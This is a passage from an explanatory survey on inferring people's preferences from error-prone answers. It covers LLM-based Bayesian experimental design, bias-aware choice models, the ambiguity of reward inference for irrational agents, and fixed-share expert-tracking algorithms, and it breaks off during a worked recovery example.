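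A rejected hypothesis can also come back, which was impossible for the eliminated weights in the flat example. The language model writes a new list at every turn, and it can write "koala" again. But the program tests each new proposal against the whole conversation, which still includes the wrong answer about mammals, so the koala fails again however many correct answers the user has given since. The score barely changes from one turn to the next because the program computes the probability of an answer from the hypothesis and the question alone.

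The language model may not even propose the koala again, because it is prompted in the game for candidates that satisfy every clue, and after the slip a koala no longer does.

Paragraphs about taste are easier to adjust than the names of animals. The set will rarely contain the paragraph that best describes a viewer, so false elimination here means losing every accurate profile. Suppose a viewer who hates horror picks a horror film by accident. The language model can write a new profile in which the viewer dislikes horror except for old ghost stories. This profile passes the test and is still mostly right. The neural networks in batch cutting may also have survived false answers by fitting an exception.

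The program keeps the conversation and tests hypotheses against it, so an elimination lasts only as long as the answer that caused it. If the user notices the slip and corrects the answer, the koala can pass at the next turn. A program that stored only the surviving hypotheses would have to start again. Either way, someone has to notice the mistake. In 20 Questions, the program asks "Is it a wombat?" when only the wombat is left, and a no reveals that something has gone wrong, but the film task has no similar check.

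### Results on 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and assorted things. Six language models each served as the questioner. The questioner was not given the list of targets, so its hypotheses could be anything it could name. A separate copy of the model was given the target and answered the questions.

The table gives the percentage of targets that the questioner identified by the end of the game. Under direct prompting, the language model generates its own questions. "Even splits" is an older strategy that chooses the question dividing the hypotheses most equally. The researchers added their own filter to this strategy.

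| Targets and model | Direct prompting | BED-LLM without filter | Even splits with filter | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, GPT-4o | 45% | 25% | 83% | 93% |
| Animals, Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 25% | 49% | 63% |
| Celebrities, GPT-4o | 45% | 52% | 63% | 86% |
| Celebrities, Mistral-Large | 19% | 31% | 63% | 91% |
| Things, GPT-4o | 34% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| Things, Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 11% | 12% | 26% |

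Removing the filter lowered the success rate in all 18 combinations of model and target set, by 15 to 70 percentage points. The standard errors are at most five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. With GPT-4o on animals, the filter mattered more than the rule for choosing questions. Choosing questions that split the hypotheses evenly identified 83% of the animals with the filter, while choosing by information gain without the filter identified 25%, fewer than direct prompting. This makes sense because the program designs its questions to separate its current hypotheses, and a question that separates impossible hypotheses is wasted.

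This is strong evidence that checking a language model's proposals against the conversation is worthwhile. But the comparison doesn't show whether hard elimination is better than graded weights, because every version used either the hard filter or no filter. A version that multiplied the weight on Rosa Parks by 0.01 after the answer about gender might have done just as well.

The gains also require more computing time. Running 100 games about animals on Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with direct prompting.

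### Film preferences

For the second task, Choudhury and colleagues used ratings from 200 real users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. OpenAI's o3 model turned each user's ratings into a paragraph about their tastes. A language model then simulated the user by answering questions based on this paragraph.

The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After each question, it recommended ten films, which the language model playing the user rated from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers present the average ratings only as graphs. BED-LLM finished with the highest average rating for every model and was usually ahead by the third question, but its lead was smaller than in 20 Questions.

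The filter alone seems to have contributed less here. A version that kept the filter but chose the question whose answer was hardest to predict did no better than direct prompting. Such a question can be a poor one because its answer may be irrelevant. For example, people's favourite ice cream is hard to predict, but knowing it doesn't help predict which films they like.

This task is also a weak test of false elimination. The questioner bases its recommendations on the conversation itself and only checks them for consistency with the answers. If the filter had removed every accurate profile, the next questions would have been less useful, but the recommendations could still have been good.

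### Answers from a different model

A language model that simulates the user rarely gives an answer that the filter would penalize. Suppose that the questioner and the simulated user are copies of the same model, and that the user always gives the answer the model considers most probable. That answer has a probability of at least 0.5 when there are two options and at least 0.2 when there are five, so the true hypothesis would never fall below the threshold, however long the conversation. The two copies had different prompts in the experiments, so they did not match perfectly, but the match was probably far closer than it would be between a language model and a person.

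Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated both tasks with one model asking the questions and another answering them, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. In one film-task pairing, where Qwen2.5-72B asked and GPT-4o-mini answered, the ratings for direct prompting dropped while those for BED-LLM held up.

These tests cover some systematic errors. If two models give different answers about whether a tomato is a vegetable, they will probably do so every time, much like the user who thinks koalas are bears. But two models trained on similar text may differ on few such questions. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the filter removed the right answer, because the questioner can also fail by never generating it. The tests don't cover slips, since the simulated users did not misclick or tire, and they answered each question without remembering the earlier ones. Choudhury and colleagues avoided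 human participants because of the complications involved.

The researchers also extended the game to 50 questions with one model, and BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn. If human answers cleared the threshold 97% of the time, the true target would pass all 50 tests in only 22% of games, though many games would end before the 50th question.

### Zero-or-one answers and graded weights

Earlier systems were even stricter. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) tried to find out which of ten similar products a shopper wanted. For each product, GPT-4 scored each of the shopper's answers 1 if it was consistent with the product's description and 0 if it wasn't. A product's probability is proportional to its scores multiplied together, so a single 0 eliminates it.

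This means a mistake by either the language model or the person can eliminate the true hypothesis. If a shopper says they want a cable longer than two metres and GPT-4 misreads the length in the description, the program eliminates the right cable even though the shopper answered correctly. BED-LLM has the same weakness, but less severely, because a language model that is merely unsure can still give an answer a probability above 0.2.

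Piriyakulkij and colleagues evaluated their system on 150 shopping tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the shopper. When it chose the most informative of eight candidate questions, the system did better after three questions than either of two simpler prompting methods did after four. Short conversations suit this kind of filter because each question risks eliminating the right product. If the shopper and the scorer together make an error on 5% of questions, the right product has an 81% chance of remaining after four.

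Other systems use the language model's judgements to change the weight of each hypothesis. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns how a person organises their fridge. A language model proposes preferences in words, such as fruit on the top shelf, until every preference in the set fits all of the user's demonstrations. The robot then asks the user yes-or-no questions. To score the user's answers, a language model answers the same questions as a user with each preference would. The more strongly it favours the opposite answer, the more weight that preference loses.

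The system therefore combines hard elimination with graded weights. Later answers can make up for a mistaken answer, but they cannot restore the true preference if a misplaced apple in a demonstration eliminated it before the first question. Wang and colleagues assume that the initial set contains the true preference or an equivalent one. On 100 test cases with a simulated user, the system found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions.

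*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) scores hypotheses with a conventional statistical model rather than the language model. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news, such as whether an article is about science, and turns comparisons into readable questions. The statistical model holds a population of *particles*, each a complete set of feature weights. It multiplies each particle's own weight by the Boltzmann probability of the reader's choice under its feature weights, then draws new particles from a distribution fitted to the weighted ones.

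Handa and colleagues tested this system on real people, about 40 for each version. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. The particles predicted these choices better than a language model that had read the same questions and answers. The participants presumably made some mistakes, but the system still learned something useful about them. However, it could learn only about the ten features that GPT-4 had listed, so it loses some of the freedom that makes hypotheses in words attractive.

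### Follow-ups in 2026

Much of the work that followed BED-LLM concerns which question to ask. *CA-BED* (2026) plans several turns ahead, using likelihoods estimated by a language model. It raised success rates in guessing games by an average of 21.8 percentage points over direct prompting, but added 1.8 turns per conversation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead trains a language model to find good questions through reasoning, rewarding it for the information it gathers over several steps.

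*GUIDE* (2026) updates beliefs by turning free-text statements of preference into scores and using them as likelihoods to reweight particles. A remark such as "I don't really like horror" can make some hypotheses less probable without deleting any. The system also elicits categorical rules, because weights cannot express them, but a carelessly stated rule may be harder to undo.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, question whether language models still need a system like BED-LLM. They tested newer models on 20 Questions and on an artificial task of identifying an invented protein from measurements. Models that answered immediately were bad at updating their beliefs. Those that could reason first did much better, and one stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may perform about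 as well updating their own beliefs as using BED-LLM's fixed procedure.

A model that updates its own beliefs can still eliminate hypotheses outright. In one protein problem, Filbry and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about the probabilities without simulating the measurements. The model gave two of the four proteins a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence could raise, when the correct values were 0.16 and 0.26. With access to a programming tool, the same model ran a simulation and estimated 0.15 and 0.27. A designer can see and change BED-LLM's threshold, but no such setting controls the zeros a language model produces in its own reasoning.

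## Choices that depend on context or follow a bias

Even a program that updates its probabilities correctly can learn the wrong preference if it assumes the wrong choice rule. For example, the renter who reads the weekly adverts has a true weight of w = 0.6 but always answers no at t = 0.55. If the program assumes a 10% error rate, each no multiplies the odds of w = 0.5 over w = 0.6 by nine, so five repetitions favour the wrong weight by about 59,000 to one. If the renter instead slipped at random 10% of the time, five repetitions would favour the true weight by at least 729 to one in 92% of cases.

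Assuming an error rate of 40% only slows this down, since twenty repetitions still make the odds about 3,300 to one. Measuring the error rate would make things worse. This renter never reverses a choice, so the calculation applied earlier to repeated lottery choices would put the error rate at zero, and the method would become hard elimination again.

An experiment in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* produced a similar failure in language models. The researchers took test questions on 29 cognitive biases and paired a sound answer to each with a biased one. They then marked the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a language model. The language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% of the time afterwards, at every fixed β tested between 0.1 and 1.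 When the labels were split equally between sound and biased answers, the trained model gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time. In the first case, the model learned almost nothing from the quarter of labels that were right, because the majority always favored the biased answer.

### How a decoy changes a choice

Some systematic errors depend on which other options are present. In the shop with two menus, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 60% to 80%, an example of what psychologists call the attraction effect.

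No fixed ranking of the products can explain a customer who switches from the competitor to the target when the decoy appears. If the customer always takes the best option, the first choice eliminates every hypothesis that ranks the target higher, and the second eliminates every hypothesis that ranks the competitor higher. The Boltzmann rule cannot explain a rise in the target's share above 60% either, because under that rule a new option takes customers from the others in proportion to their shares.

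*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a psychological model in which such a switch can come from stable preferences. The model assumes that people have only a rough estimate of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus a random error. They also compare pairs of options feature by feature, judging which is better or whether the two are about equal, and they sometimes get this wrong. They then choose the option with the highest expected utility, given these estimates and comparisons.

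A simplified case shows why a decoy matters. Suppose a renter cares equally about rent and commute, and can tell which flat is better on each but not by how much. Each flat's score on each feature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With two flats, the better score on a feature averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so a cheap flat and a near flat both have an expected total of 1. Then an agent adds a decoy that is slightly more expensive and slightly further away than the near flat. With three flats, the best, middle and worst scores on a feature average 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25.

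| Flat | Expected rent score | Expected commute score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flat | 0.75 (best) | 0.25 (worst) | 1.00 |
| Near flat | 0.50 (middle) | 0.75 (best) | 1.25 |
| Decoy | 0.25 (worst) | 0.50 (middle) | 0.75 |

The near flat hasn't changed, but it now beats another flat on both features, which gives the renter some evidence that it is good. In the full model, the renter also has a rough estimate of each total, and the less reliable that estimate is, the more the renter relies on the rankings. A renter who knew the totals exactly would ignore the decoy.

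### Making the model usable

An observer sees the options and the choice, but not what the person perceived. To calculate the likelihood of a choice, the observer has to average over every possible set of perceptions, and for each set work out what utilities the person would expect. Neither calculation has a practical exact solution. De Peuter and colleagues replace them with two neural networks, which they train on simulated choices:

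1. The program draws a set of options, a utility function and a level of noise, then simulates what a person would perceive.
2. One network learns to predict the true utilities from these perceptions. Because training minimises the squared error, its best possible prediction is the expected utility that the model requires.
3. The other network learns to predict which option the person would choose, given the options, the utility function and the noise, but not the perceptions.

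The program can then infer the person's utilities and noise together by using the second network, which De Peuter and colleagues call a surrogate for the original model, as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. On menus of three lotteries, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the slower original calculation in 92% of cases. The researchers also found that the surrogate reproduced the original model's range of preference reversals, although it responded less to changes in the noise.

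They compared it with simpler models on four sets of human choices. One rival was the Bradley–Terry model, the usual form of the Boltzmann rule. Another was the linear context logit, which makes no assumption about why context matters but lets the average features of a menu shift the person's weights:

weights used in a choice = stable weights + A × (average features of the options)

where the program learns the matrix A from the data. The researchers also built a combined model that adds this shift to the surrogate. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood on choices it had not been trained on. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

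| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels (three per menu) | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts (pairs) | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars (six per menu) | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties (three per menu) | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model predicted significantly better than the simpler ones on every dataset except the cars, where the linear context logit did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few menus of cars to train the first network properly. The surrogate on its own also predicted worse than the linear context logit on the voting districts, which they attribute to interactions between features that the surrogate cannot represent.

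A model can predict choices well without having found the right utilities. In the study of voting districts, small groups of participants had also ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues checked whether the utilities inferred from the pairs would produce the same rankings, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The linear context logit predicted the choices better than the surrogate, but it scored 0.29 on the rankings and the surrogate scored 0.62. Keeping only the model that predicted best would have discarded the one whose utilities agreed better with the rankings.

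This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only six sets of rankings. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) is too low for six comparisons, so the test presumably counted repeated fits of the model as separate evidence. The researchers also had to restrict the noise parameters using prior knowledge to get utilities that agreed with the rankings. The participants judged which district was most compact, not which one they wanted.

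The rental property data are closer to a real session with one user, since each of 75 participants had answered at least 530 questions. The researchers let each model pick up to 25 of these questions, one at a time, and predict the answers to the rest. Both versions of the surrogate outperformed the simpler models from the first question. The surrogate starts with several context effects built in, whereas the linear context logit has to learn each one from scratch, and this difference matters most when there are few answers. The surrogate can handle only menus of a fixed size, so a program that sometimes offered two flats and sometimes three would need a separate network for each menu size.

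### Temptation and false beliefs

People can also depart from the best plan in predictable ways over time. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the present value of a reward is

reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

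Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this bias into a program that infers people's preferences from where they walk to eat. In one example, Alice can choose between a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a donut shop. She sets off towards the café, but on the way she passes the further donut branch and goes in.

Suppose the café is eight minutes away, the branch on the route is six minutes away, and the nearest branch, in another direction, is five. Alice values the café at 10 and a donut at 6, and k is 1 per minute.

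| Where Alice is | Nearest branch | Branch on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 | 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11 |
| One minute from the branch on the route | not on her way | 6 ÷ 2 = 3.00 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 |

Alice is a *naive* planner because she does not foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

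A hard test that assumes optimal planning rejects Alice's true preference, because someone who valued the café more would have eaten there. It also rejects the donut hypothesis, because someone who valued donuts more would have gone to the nearest branch. If the program recorded only what she ate, it would keep the donut hypothesis and permanently eliminate the true one. A test that assumes naive discounting with k = 1 predicts Alice's route exactly from her true values. It still rejects the donut hypothesis, since even an impatient donut lover would have chosen the nearest branch.

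Modelling the bias works only if its assumed strength, k, is roughly right. With k = 1, Alice's route fits any donut value between 50% and 67% of the café's. With k = 5, the range is 38% to 63%. With k = 0.1, no values fit, so a program that fixed k there would eliminate her true preference. Inferring k along with the preferences is therefore safer. In this example, the program would still conclude that Alice does not like donuts more than the café, because that preference doesn't fit her route at any value of k.

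That conclusion also depends on what Alice knew. If she didn't know about the nearest branch, liking donuts is enough to explain her walk. Evans and colleagues therefore infer preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planner and random noise together. Their program calculates a probability for each combination on a grid and eliminates none outright.

### A comparison with human judges

These examples had no true preference to check against, so Evans and colleagues tested whether people's conclusions matched the program's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café. They then rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the longer route. In another, people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences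 more often than temptation. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation when the researchers converted its probabilities into the same categories.

One test used three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A version of the program that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

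With only 50 judges, 54% is not reliably different from an even split. Still, the result suggests that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. It can't show that these people are right, because agreement between a program and human judges only means that both interpret behaviour in similar ways. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard as a priority for later work.

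### When every reward hypothesis fits

Each bias that a designer adds to the choice rule gives wrong hypotheses another way to fit the choices and avoid elimination. For example, the renter discussed earlier answered yes, yes, yes, no, no, no. Suppose the adverts multiply the felt size of a difference in rent by a factor f, where f = 1 means no distortion. The renter then chooses as if w/(1 − w) were multiplied by f. If f can be any positive number, all nine weights fit the answers without any slips.

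| Weight on rent | Distortion f that fits the answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 9 |
| 0.3 | about 2.3 |
| 0.5 | about 1 |
| 0.6 | about 0.67 |
| 0.9 | about 0.11 |

More questions of the same kind would only determine f more precisely for each weight.

This is a small instance of a general result that Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented in 2018. They call the link from rewards to behaviour a *planner*, and write

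p(R) = π

where R is a reward function, p the planner and π the person's policy. For any R and any π, there is a planner that makes the equation true. The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply ignore R and always output π. A program that allows every planner therefore eliminates no reward function, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever a robot does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the robot's regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

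Some ambiguity in reward learning, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless. Observing a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can remove much of the rest. But the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong describe persists across all environments, because the planner can specify what the person does in each of them.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then list three explanations that fit any behaviour:

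- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the behaviour directly.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

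Their case that realistic explanations are longer is mostly qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. It also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. But another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it is given. These reversals add almost nothing to the length, so even if the true explanation were the simplest, simplicity would barely distinguish it from one in which the person hates everything they seem to want.

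Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not exclude these explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not other explanations that divide the complexity more evenly.

### Assumptions that restrict the planner

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that learning preferences requires *normative assumptions*, not that it is hopeless. These assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot establish them. People evidently make such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally. But judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

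The most common assumption is that people mostly do what is best for them, and it can work well in practice. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers learned from 110 million trips, which reportedly improved route quality by 16–24%. A driver who avoids a road out of habit would still appear to dislike it, but this may matter little for recommending routes. However, the method does not reveal when the assumption fails. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

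A designer can also allow a bias but limit its size. If the weekly adverts can make a difference in rent look up to a third smaller, but never larger, f lies between 0.67 and 1. The renter's answers then eliminate every weight except 0.5 and 0.6. The program could separate these two by quoting the same rents by the month. A yes at t = 0.55 would indicate w = 0.6, as long as monthly rents give the renter an accurate impression. If weekly rents were the accurate ones and monthly rents exaggerated the difference, the same answers would indicate w = 0.5. The designer has to decide which presentation to trust, as with the shop's two menus.

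### Evidence beyond the choice

Knowing how a person reached a decision can sometimes reveal which reward they were pursuing when the decision alone doesn't. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

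If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. This would distinguish the two motives, as long as we knew what the variables stood for. With a human Alice, we would need to know what her brain states represent. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that also requires assumptions about how she acts on her preferences.

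What we already know about a person can also help explain a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. A program using strict elimination would discard every hypothesis in which Ben prefers tuna, unless its choice rule allowed for false beliefs.

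De Font-Reaulx also argues that a program can infer some values from others. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will probably value being vaccinated. The program could expose a poor hypothesis, such as that the person simply enjoys injections, by checking it against what they do about flu in other situations. The argument is theoretical and assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which is itself a normative assumption, although a fairly weak one.

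### Detecting biased answers

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* relies on outside knowledge of particular biases. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the preferred answer, and the program gives that comparison its own β:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (c − D)))

where c is the probability at which β falls to one half and s controls how sharply it falls. A comparison that looks biased therefore has little effect on the learned reward. With three biased labels for every sound one, this raised the share of sound answers from 1.7% to 67.6%.

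The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, and was at most one point for the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy. The researchers also used known right answers to choose s and c, and simulated all the biased labels with a program. For the renter, the method could help if some adverts quoted monthly rents and the judge flagged the weekly ones. If every advert quoted weekly rents, the method would have no better answers to rely on.

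### Inferring biases and rewards together

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a program can recover specific biases from behaviour. In its driving simulation, a driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. One simulated driver tended to ignore ice, so it drove over patches that a fully attentive driver would have avoided.

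The researchers first tried to explain this driver with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They fitted two kinds of random error, a discount rate, and a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting policy was more erratic than the driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one ice patch where the driver had used two about equally. The wrong choice rule was detectable here because the researchers allowed only a few possible rewards. If they had let the reward depend freely on every action in every position, it could have accounted for much more of the bias.

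With the right model of attention, Banerjee and colleagues recovered drivers' biases from simulated data. In the small driving world, they generated 125 trips for each of 1,000 drivers and estimated the tendencies to notice ice and traffic cones well. Their estimates for parked cars were less accurate, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that nearly every driver watches for them, whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough. However, they assumed that they knew the rewards, and left inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

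In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) infer both a utility function and a choice rule, though for language models rather than people. The models play three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared interest, such as preserving a common resource. The utility function covers the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The choice rule allows for discounting, planning only one step ahead, imprecise choices, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses.

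This list allows only a few departures from optimal play, so it avoids the problem that any reward can fit the choices when every departure is allowed. Some of the items still overlap. For instance, planning one step ahead is the same as full planning with a discount factor of zero, so the data may not always distinguish short-sightedness from impatience. Fitting preferences and biases together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play.

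A method can predict choices better and still divide behaviour wrongly between preferences and biases, as the voting districts illustrate. Abels and colleagues also ran a check that would be hard to arrange with people. They instructed each language model to play as one of 24 characters with stated priorities, then compared those priorities with the ones the method inferred. The two broadly agreed, but the inferred weights varied between models and games. Where the stated and inferred priorities differ, either the language model did not follow its instructions or the method inferred the wrong priorities from its choices, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which.

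## Minimum weights and reintroduced hypotheses

An assumed error rate keeps every hypothesis's weight above zero, but a long run of biased answers can reduce the true hypothesis's weight so much that only an equally long run of good answers will restore it. A retention floor shortens the recovery by limiting how far any weight can fall. The mathematics comes from *prediction with expert advice*, a branch of machine learning in which a program predicts a series of events by combining many experts' predictions.

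### Reward hypotheses as experts

An expert can be anything that makes predictions, including a reward hypothesis with its choice rule. For example, the hypothesis w = 0.6 predicts that the renter will take the cheaper flat whenever t is below 0.6. Before each choice, the program collects the predictions of all N experts and makes its own. It then observes the choice and adjusts. The theory's guarantees hold however the choices arise, so they cover both slips and systematic errors.

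The *halving algorithm* predicts whatever most of the remaining experts predict, then drops every expert that was wrong. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too. If one expert is perfect, the algorithm therefore makes at most log₂ N wrong predictions, which means three for the nine weights and 19 for a million hypotheses. But this is hard elimination, so if no expert is perfect, the algorithm eventually has no experts left, as *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) points out.

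Their alternative multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by a factor r between 0 and 1, and predicts whatever the experts with more than half of the total weight predict. If the best expert has m mismatches, the number of wrong predictions is at most

(ln N + m × ln(1/r)) ÷ ln(2/(1 + r))

The proof compares the total weight of the experts with the weight of the best expert. Each time the program is wrong, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most (1 + r)/2 of what it was. But the total can't fall below the best expert's weight, which is r^m times its starting value.

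An assumed error rate of 10% corresponds to r = 1/9. If there are nine weights and the best one has one mismatch, the program makes at most seven wrong predictions. With r = 1/2, the limit is ten. Each further mismatch raises the limit by 3.7 at r = 1/9 but only 2.4 at r = 1/2, so the gentler penalty, r = 1/2, gives a lower limit for people who make many mistakes.

These bounds limit the number of wrong predictions but don't guarantee that the program identifies the true reward. For the renter who reads the weekly adverts, the best expert is w = 0.5, which is the wrong hypothesis but has no mismatches. At r = 1/9, the program makes at most three wrong predictions, however long the session, while its weight moves to w = 0.5. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that if k experts each have at most m mismatches, N/k replaces N in the bound. Having several hypotheses that fit equally well therefore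 makes prediction easier, but it also makes it harder to tell which one is true.

### Giving weight back after every answer

If the website switches from weekly to monthly rents halfway through the session, the best expert changes from w = 0.5 to w = 0.6. A bound that compares the program with any single expert is then no longer very useful.

Littlestone and Warmuth handle such changes with a version of their algorithm that cuts a weight only if it is above γ/N of the total, where γ is a number the designer chooses. No expert's weight falls below rγ/N of the total, so the program can recover after each change. With nine experts, r = 1/2 and γ = 0.1, it makes at most 23 wrong predictions in each stretch between changes, plus about three for each mismatch of that stretch's best expert. The limit is high because it has to hold for the worst possible sequence of choices.

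Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, used a different rule, known as *fixed share*. After the usual update, each expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the program divides equally among the others:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × (1 − old weight) ÷ (N − 1)

An expert whose weight has fallen to zero gets α/(N − 1) back, so this is the retention floor.

The bound for fixed share applies to experts that state probabilities. The loss on each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the choice the person made. Over T answers, compare the program with a sequence of experts that divides the session into s stretches and uses one expert for each. In the form that Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, give, the program's extra loss is at most

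ln N + (s − 1) × ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − s) × ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term accounts for the loss from finding the first good expert, the second for the loss from each change, and the third for the loss from redistributing weight when nothing has changed. With nine weights, 100 answers, one change and α = 1%, the extra loss is at most 9.9. The program then gives each choice, on geometric average, at least 91% of the probability that the best expert for that stretch gave it. With α = 8%, the figure is 86%.

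Herbster and Warmuth state that their algorithms predict almost as well as if they had found the best division into stretches, although they do not find it.

Adamskiy and colleagues also worked out the worst case exactly. It begins with an answer to which a good expert had given zero probability, which is how hard elimination removes a hypothesis. Fixed share restores that expert's weight to α/(N − 1) before the next answer. Adamskiy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on fixed share's worst-case guarantees for every stretch at once.

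Fixed share can recover because it makes the same predictions as a combination of many Bayesian learners, as Adamskiy and colleagues proved. A fresh learner starts after every answer, and learners that have predicted well get more weight. When the website switches to monthly rents, one learner starts at that moment and learns only from unbiased answers, so it soon predicts better than the older ones.

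The fraction α is also the assumed probability that the best expert changes between one answer and the next, so a designer who sets a floor this way makes an assumption about the person. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet proposed a way to tune α automatically. Its extra loss is the same as for estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads, but its memory use grows with the length of the session.

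Some people may alternate between a few patterns of choice. A renter, for instance, might read weekly adverts on weekdays and monthly ones at weekends. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, return the shared weight to earlier posteriors instead of spreading it evenly across all hypotheses. A hypothesis that did well last weekend then regains weight faster than one that has never done well. Once the program has found the renter's two hypotheses out of a million, choosing the right one after each change takes about one bit instead of twenty.

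### Recovery times for the renter

With nine weights and α = 8%, fixed share keeps every weight between 1% and 92%. Recovery times are easier to calculate for a program that just raises any weight below 1% to 1%. Suppose that after the weekly adverts, w = 0.5 has a weight of 92% and the other eight hypotheses have 1% each. The website then switches to monthly rents, and the renter starts to answer yes at t = 0.55.

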